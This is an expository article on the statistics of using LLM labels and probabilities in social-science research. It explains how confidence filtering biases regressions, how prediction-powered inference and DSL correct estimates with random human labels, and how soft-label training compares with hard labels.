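Many researchers use LLM probabilities only as inputs to a regression or as training data for a smaller model. Across thousands of comments, errors that seem tolerable individually can distort the final result.

### A slope that shrinks

Wang and colleagues, who audited LLM confidence on social-science ratings, also tested how that confidence affects a regression about monetary policy. Economists classify sentences from the minutes of the US Federal Reserve's rate-setting committee as *hawkish* (leaning toward higher interest rates) or *dovish* (leaning toward lower ones). GPT-5-nano rated about 4,000 sentences from 37 sets of minutes on a scale from 0 (dovish) to 100 (hawkish). To calculate the stance for each date, the researchers subtracted the number of dovish sentences from the number of hawkish ones and divided by the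 total. They then regressed this stance on the change in consumer prices. The standard errors below were calculated from their t-statistics.

| Labels | Slope | Standard error | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 0.0855 | 0.0094 | 0.70 |
| GPT-5-nano, all sentences | 0.0477 | 0.0061 | 0.64 |
| GPT-5-nano, confidence above 90 only | 0.0261 | 0.0054 | 0.40 |

The 95% interval for the second row, about 0.035 to 0.060, looks precise but excludes the slope from human labels. A researcher with only the LLM's labels would see no sign of this discrepancy.

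Random mistakes are enough to shrink a slope. If an LLM swaps hawkish and dovish on a share e of the sentences, regardless of inflation, the slope is multiplied by 1 − 2e. Swapping 22% of the labels would account for the drop from 0.0855 to 0.0477. Mistakes that depend on inflation could raise or lower the slope.

Keeping only the answers the LLM is confident about may well raise the accuracy of the remaining labels, but the remaining sentences are no longer a random sample. In the following invented example, each set of minutes has 100 sentences, and the LLM labels all of them correctly but is over 90% confident only about the blunt ones.

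| Inflation | Blunt hawkish | Blunt dovish | Hedged hawkish | Hedged dovish | Stance, all sentences | Stance, blunt only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 18 | 22 | 12 | 48 | −0.4 | −0.1 |
| High | 22 | 18 | 48 | 12 | +0.4 | +0.1 |

The committee's stance differs by 0.8 between the two dates, but the filter cuts the difference to 0.2 because most of the change was in the hedged sentences. Wang and colleagues attribute their result to the LLM's miscalibrated confidence, but better calibration would not help in this example, where every retained label is right. Their regression covers one model and 37 dates, which is too narrow to establish how often filtering does harm. Still, the same distortion can occur whenever the ambiguity of a text is related to the variable under study. For example, if users of one platform post slurs and users of another prefer insinuation, a confidence filter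 will make the second platform look less abusive than it is.

Even highly accurate labels can produce unreliable confidence intervals. In *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference*, Egami, Hinck and colleagues (2023) simulated a regression with labels that were 90% accurate. The 95% confidence intervals contained the true value only 40% of the time.

### Correcting the total with a random sample

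The remedy is to use the LLM's output for every item and human labels for a random sample of them. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, developed one version of this, abbreviated PPI, and Egami and colleagues developed another, *design-based supervised learning* (DSL). For averages and linear regressions, both amount to replacing each item's outcome with

g + (S/π)(Y − g).

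Y is the human label for an item, 1 for "hateful" and 0 for "not hateful", and g is the LLM's prediction. Before labeling begins, the researcher sets π, the probability that the item will go to a human. S is 1 if it did and 0 if it did not. An item without a human label keeps the prediction g. For an item with a human label, the researcher divides the difference Y − g by π and adds the result to g, because the item represents about 1/π similar items.

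S equals 1 with probability π, so S/π is 1 on average. The corrected outcome therefore averages g + (Y − g) = Y, the human label, for any value of g.

Suppose the LLM gives a probability of 0.9 to a comment that human coders would label "not hateful", and a quarter of all comments go to the coders.

| | Probability | Corrected outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Coders label the comment | 25% | 0.9 + 4 × (0 − 0.9) = −2.7 |
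| They do not | 75% | 0.9 |
| Average | | 0 |

The average is exactly the human label, even though the LLM was badly wrong. A value of −2.7 is not a valid probability, but it is used only in averages and regressions. Rounding it up to 0 would raise the average to 0.675 and bring back most of the bias. Linear regression coefficients are weighted sums of the outcomes, so they are also right on average. In the monetary-policy example, economists could label a random sample of sentences from the minutes and recover, on average, the slope that human labels would give, however poor GPT-5-nano's ratings were.

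The proof requires every item to have a known probability π above zero of being labeled by a human. If people check only the low-confidence answers, π is zero for the rest, and no formula can correct for the LLM's confident mistakes. The proof also requires that the prediction g not be fitted to the label used to correct it, a condition that *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) stresses.

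That condition matters for DSL because its g is a model trained to predict the human label from the LLM's output and the other variables in the regression, rather than the LLM's output itself. To keep each label out of its own prediction, DSL uses *cross-fitting*, which splits the items as in cross-validation and predicts each part with a model trained on the others. In tests on 18 datasets, Egami and colleagues found that DSL had low bias and reliable confidence intervals, with overall errors comparable to those of methods without those guarantees.

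### How many human labels the LLM saves

The LLM's accuracy affects the width of the confidence interval. For an average, with n labeled items and N unlabeled ones, Angelopoulos and colleagues give the 95% interval as

estimate ± 1.96 √(σ²(g − Y)/n + σ²(g)/N),

where σ² stands for the variance of the quantity in parentheses. With human labels alone, it is ± 1.96 √(σ²(Y)/n). N is usually large, so the comparison comes down to whether g − Y varies less than Y does.

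Suppose coders label 500 random comments and leave 9,500 unlabeled. They label 22% of the 500 as hateful, while the LLM's probabilities average 31% on the same comments and 30% on the others. The corrected estimate is 30 − (31 − 22) = 21%. If the difference between the LLM's probability and the human label (0 or 1) has a standard deviation of 0.30, and the probability itself has one of 0.35, the interval is ±2.7 points. The 500 human labels alone would give ±3.6 points, and matching ±2.7 without the LLM would take about 890 labels.

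A bad LLM can widen the interval. If the standard deviation of g − Y were 0.50, the result would be ±4.4 points, worse than ignoring the LLM. *PPI++* (2023) prevents this with a weight λ:

λg + (S/π)(Y − λg).

Setting λ = 0 leaves out the LLM, and setting λ = 1 gives the original formula. The method picks the λ that gives the narrowest interval. In theory and in its experiments, the result was essentially never worse than with λ fixed at 0 or 1.

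With a well-chosen λ and many unlabeled items, a project needs about 1 − ρ² times as many human labels as it would without the LLM, where ρ is the correlation between g and Y. A correlation of 0.7 saves about half the labels, 0.5 saves a quarter, and 0.3 saves only 9%. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) provides formulas and software for planning such studies. According to the paper, researchers who count LLM predictions as human labels will plan samples that are too small.

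### Probabilities or hard labels as input

A researcher can use either the LLM's full probabilities or just its top category (the hard label) as g. Wang and Li compared the two on three datasets, taking each hard label from the same response as the probabilities.

- *News opinion* has 3,575 sentences that five experts each labeled as factual, mixed or opinion. The regressions compare left-wing and right-wing outlets with centrist ones.
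- *Hate speech* has 2,974 comments with one to five votes each. The regressions compare Twitter and YouTube with Reddit.
- *Protest events* has 4,271 news stories, each with one label for the type of event. The regressions compare years and US regions.

GPT-5.6 Luna, Claude Sonnet 5 and Qwen3-32B each wrote out a probability for every category, with reasoning turned off. On the two datasets with repeated votes, these probabilities were closer than hard labels to the vote shares in all six comparisons, with an average Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD) of 0.13 to 0.28 versus 0.23 to 0.33. This is an easy test to pass because a hard label can't match a split vote.

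The regressions are a harder test. Wang and Li revealed the human labels for a random sample, estimated the coefficients, and repeated this 2,000 times. The error is the typical distance, in percentage points, between these estimates and the coefficients estimated from all the human labels. "Direct" correction uses the LLM's output as g, and "learned" correction uses DSL. Each cell shows the error with probabilities, then with hard labels.

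| Data and model | No correction | Direct correction | Learned correction | Human labels only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech, Luna | 4.62 / 4.86 | 5.78 / 5.99 | 4.81 / 4.86 | 5.23 |
| Hate speech, Sonnet 5 | 5.16 / 5.51 | 4.84 / 5.67 | 4.66 / 4.81 | 5.23 |
| Hate speech, Qwen3 | 3.84 / 3.26 | 5.62 / 6.25 | 4.78 / 4.81 | 5.23 |
| Protest events, Luna | 3.80 / 3.98 | 4.40 / 5.21 | 4.12 / 4.26 | 5.19 |
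| Protest events, Sonnet 5 | 3.46 / 3.47 | 4.38 / 5.34 | 4.09 / 4.26 | 5.19 |
| Protest events, Qwen3 | 4.06 / 3.41 | 4.53 / 5.40 | 4.30 / 4.40 | 5.19 |

Probabilities beat hard labels in only five of nine comparisons across the three datasets without correction, but in all nine with it. They lowered the error by 3.4% to 20.8% with direct correction and by 0.57% to 4.08% with learned correction. The gain is probably smaller with learned correction because a model fitted to human labels can repair some of the errors in hard labels.

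With hard labels, direct correction was worse than using human labels alone in every row of the table. With probabilities, it was worse only for Luna and Qwen3 on hate speech. The weight λ should prevent such losses, but Wang and Li did not use it. Learned correction with probabilities beat human labels alone in all nine comparisons.

The uncorrected probabilities did better than the learned correction in five of the six rows because, with 300 labeled comments or 450 labeled events, sampling noise in the correction was larger than the bias it removed. More labels reduce this noise but don't reduce the bias in uncorrected estimates. With 600 labeled comments, Qwen3's corrected error on hate speech fell to 3.21, below both of its uncorrected errors. On news opinion, direct correction cut the error of Qwen3's probabilities from 16.80 to 9.82. Without human labels, a researcher can't tell whether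 correction will reduce the error, and uncorrected estimates have no trustworthy confidence interval. Learned correction produced intervals that contained the right coefficient about 93% to 95% of the time.

Using probabilities instead of hard labels in the learned correction modestly reduced the number of human annotations needed for the same accuracy. The reduction was 5.7% to 11.9% on news opinion and 6.8% to 11.1% on protest events. On hate speech with 150 labeled comments, it was 5.7% for Sonnet 5, 1.5% for Qwen3 and roughly zero for Luna. With fewer than 150 labeled comments, Luna's probabilities did worse than its hard labels.

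Luna's probabilities were nearly hard labels, since 88% of the comments received 95% or more for one category. Converting probabilities to log-ratios, which spread out values near 0 and 1, cut Luna's error by 4.2% but slightly raised the error for the other two models.

Wang and Li also ran a simulation in which the "probabilities" added no information to the hard labels, because the top category always got 70% and each of the others got 15%. The learned correction gained nothing from them, so the benefit comes from the extra information that real probabilities carry. Storing those probabilities requires no extra annotation, so they are worth keeping if a project may later run a regression. The method's target is still the human labels, so it can't remove a bias that the coders share.

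### Letting confidence decide what people label

Filtering by confidence biased the monetary-policy slope, but confidence can safely guide which items people label, as long as every item has some chance of being selected. *Can Unconfident LLM Annotations Be Used for Confident Conclusions?* (Gligorić, Zrnic and colleagues, 2024) applies this idea in *confidence-driven inference*, which builds on the corrected outcome with the weight λ.

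For one item, the correction adds a variance of (Y − g)²(1 − π)/π. Given a fixed number of human labels, the total is smallest when π is proportional to the expected size of the LLM's error. An item on which the LLM is likely to be three times as far off should be three times as likely to go to a human. Nobody knows the error in advance, so the method estimates it:

1. The LLM labels every text and, in a second prompt, states the probability that its label is right.
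2. People label a first batch of texts.
3. A small model learns to predict the LLM's squared error from its stated confidence.
4. The researcher sets π in proportion to the square root of the predicted error, collects more labels, and updates the small model every 50 to 100 labels or so.

Because of the third step, overconfidence does little harm. An LLM whose answers are right 70% of the time at a stated confidence of 95% is still useful if they are right 90% of the time at a stated confidence of 99%.

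The table shows results for GPT-4o with 500 human labels. The first column of numbers gives the share of 90% confidence intervals that contained the right value when the researchers used only LLM labels. The other two columns show how much precision the LLM added to the human labels. A gain of 30% means the result was as precise as one from 650 human labels.

| Quantity | Coverage, LLM labels only | Gain, uniform sampling with λ = 1 | Gain, confidence-driven |
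|---|---|---|---|
| Effect of hedging on perceived politeness | 52% | −17% | +30% |
| Effect of "we" and "us" on perceived politeness | 69% | −8% | +319% |
| Link between words such as "expert" and concern about global warming | 0% | +14% | +103% |
| Share of left-leaning articles | 2% | +21% | +30% |
| Share of right-leaning articles | 90% | +61% | +64% |

LLM labels failed worst on global warming. Headlines with words such as "expert" or "proven" were less likely to agree that warming is a serious concern, but the LLM's labels showed the opposite. Agreement between GPT-4o and people was higher on this task than on politeness or political leaning, so an ordinary agreement check would have ranked the global warming task as the safest of the three.

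The LLM's confidence scores account for only part of the gains in the last column. The uniform method fixed λ at 1, so part of its disadvantage comes from lacking the safeguard. When Gligorić and colleagues added random noise to the confidence scores, the gain shrank but still exceeded the uniform method's, and they attribute this remaining advantage to λ. For the two politeness effects, the sampling rule also accounted for how much each text could influence the coefficient. The 319% gain may therefore come more from labeling the texts that mattered most to that regression than from the LLM's confidence.

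The safeguard λ ensures only that adding the LLM's labels doesn't hurt under a given sampling rule. If misleading confidence scores make the rule itself poor, the estimate can still be worse than one from the same number of human labels chosen uniformly. GPT-4o's confidence did track its accuracy on these tasks, but GPT-5-mini's was almost unrelated to whether its politeness or formality ratings were correct. A pilot of about 100 human labels should show whether a model's confidence tracks its accuracy. If there is no clear relationship, uniform sampling is the better choice.

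### Training on human vote shares

A second model, small enough to run on millions of comments, can also be trained on soft labels. It uses the same loss as recalibration to vote shares, −Σ pₖ log qₖ for each item, where pₖ is the target share for category k and qₖ is the model's probability. Training adjusts the model's internal score for each category in proportion to qₖ − pₖ, lowering the score when this gap is positive and raising it when negative. If the model gives the 60/40 comment an 80% chance of being hateful, the gap is 0.2, so training lowers the score for hateful. A majority label would set the target to 100%, which makes the gap −0.2 and raises the score instead.

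Singh and colleagues compared the two kinds of target on ChaosNLI, on politeness ratings with about seven votes each, and on CIFAR-10H photographs selected to include more contested ones. They trained only a small classifier on top of an existing model. Training on vote shares raised accuracy on ChaosNLI from 51.8% to 55.3% and left it unchanged on the other two. The paper reports an average reduction of 32% in Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the votes, but the reductions in its results are 13%, 16% and 32%, which average about 20%. On ChaosNLI, the correlation between the model's entropy and people's rose from 0.13 to 0.28. Training on vote shares therefore helped, but it left most of the disagreement unpredicted, even with 100 votes per item.

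Training software often accepts only hard labels. *Same Target, Different Basins* (Gheibi and Ghazizadeh, 2026) tests a workaround that draws a new hard label for each item from its vote shares before each pass through the data. The 60/40 comment is then labeled "hateful" in about 60% of the passes. For the model at 80%, the gap is −0.2 in those passes and +0.8 in the others. The average gap is 0.6 × (−0.2) + 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.2, the same as with the soft label. As when fitting a correction to single votes, sampling adds noise, mostly on contested items, but doesn't change the target.

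They trained image classifiers on CIFAR-10H and measured the soft-label loss on new images, where lower is better.

| Training target | 5 votes per image | 10 votes | All votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soft labels | 0.586 | 0.579 | 0.510 |
| A newly sampled label in each pass | 0.560 | 0.549 | 0.505 |
| Majority label | – | – | 0.728 |

With all the votes, sampling and soft labels differed by no more than chance would explain. With few votes, sampling did slightly better, perhaps because the noise stops the model from fitting the quirks of a five-person panel. That result comes from five training runs per setting, and no single comparison would remain significant after correction for multiple tests. Sampled labels need to be redrawn during training, because keeping each one for 50 passes raised the loss from 0.503 to 0.669. Sampling is a reasonable substitute for soft labels, but the choice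 between them matters far less than avoiding majority labels.

### Replacing human training labels with an LLM's

In a study of hostility toward immigrants on TikTok, Hakimi and colleagues trained four small language models on human or LLM labels. One person had labeled each of the 3,800 comments in the human training set. The researchers scored the models' predictions against the majority vote of three to six people on separate comments. The table shows macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for hostile and other comments.

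| Training labels | Cost | german-bert | ModernGBERT | gbert-base | XLM-R |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3,800 human | $316 | 0.740 | 0.726 | 0.735 | 0.725 |
| 3,800 from GPT-5.2 | $4 | 0.736 | 0.760 | 0.736 | 0.724 |
| 24,774 from GPT-5.2 | $28 | 0.718 | 0.771 | 0.759 | 0.752 |
| 24,774 from Qwen3.5 | Own hardware | 0.739 | 0.748 | 0.724 | 0.730 |

GPT-5.2 was about as good a source of training labels as people were when both supplied the same number. When it supplied six and a half times as many, it was better for three of the four models, at under a tenth of the cost. For each model, human and GPT-5.2 labels ranked the same when scoring used estimated vote shares instead of majority labels. However, the human labels were at a disadvantage because the annotators agreed only moderately, which makes one person's label a noisy guide to the majority vote used for scoring. Collecting three human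 votes per comment might have narrowed the gap, but it would have tripled the cost of the human labels.

The average scores also hide a systematic error. On comments about border control, GPT-5.2 flagged hostility 49 percentage points more often than people did, and Qwen3.5 did so 55 points more often. A small model trained on these labels would probably learn the same error.

Models trained on LLM labels were also more confident when they were wrong. The share of errors made with over 90% confidence was 2% to 14% after training on human labels, 11% to 30% with the large GPT-5.2 set and 21% to 39% with the large Qwen3.5 set. Part of this could come from having more training data. Another possible cause is that LLM labels are more consistent, since an LLM mostly applies one standard to similar comments, while six people apply six. Either way, a moderation team that reviews only low-confidence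 decisions would catch fewer of the mistakes.

### Training on LLM probabilities

Hakimi and colleagues used the LLMs' hard labels, and Singh and colleagues used human votes, so neither study tests training on LLM probabilities. In all three cases, the same loss function trains the model to match whatever targets it is given. Because the model sees thousands of similar comments, it can average out the LLM's random errors, but it will learn the LLM's overconfidence and skew.

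There is little direct evidence, and it is not encouraging. In the ChaosNLI experiment by Chen, Wang and colleagues, BERT did worse at labeling when trained on Mixtral's probabilities than when trained on a few human votes. Wang and colleagues trained a BERT model on GPT-5-nano's output, and its Brier score on the monetary-policy sentences was 0.265, worse than always predicting 50%.

Wang and Li's results show that probabilities consistently beat hard labels once human labels correct both, but ordinary training on LLM output has no such correction, so the results do not fill the gap. Recalibrating the LLM's probabilities on a few hundred random human votes before training on them therefore seems sensible, because the target would then at least estimate the vote shares. This follows from the loss function but still needs an experiment. A convincing experiment would train the same model on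 the same comments separately with human vote shares, raw LLM probabilities, recalibrated probabilities and LLM hard labels, then compare each version's predictions with many human votes on new comments.
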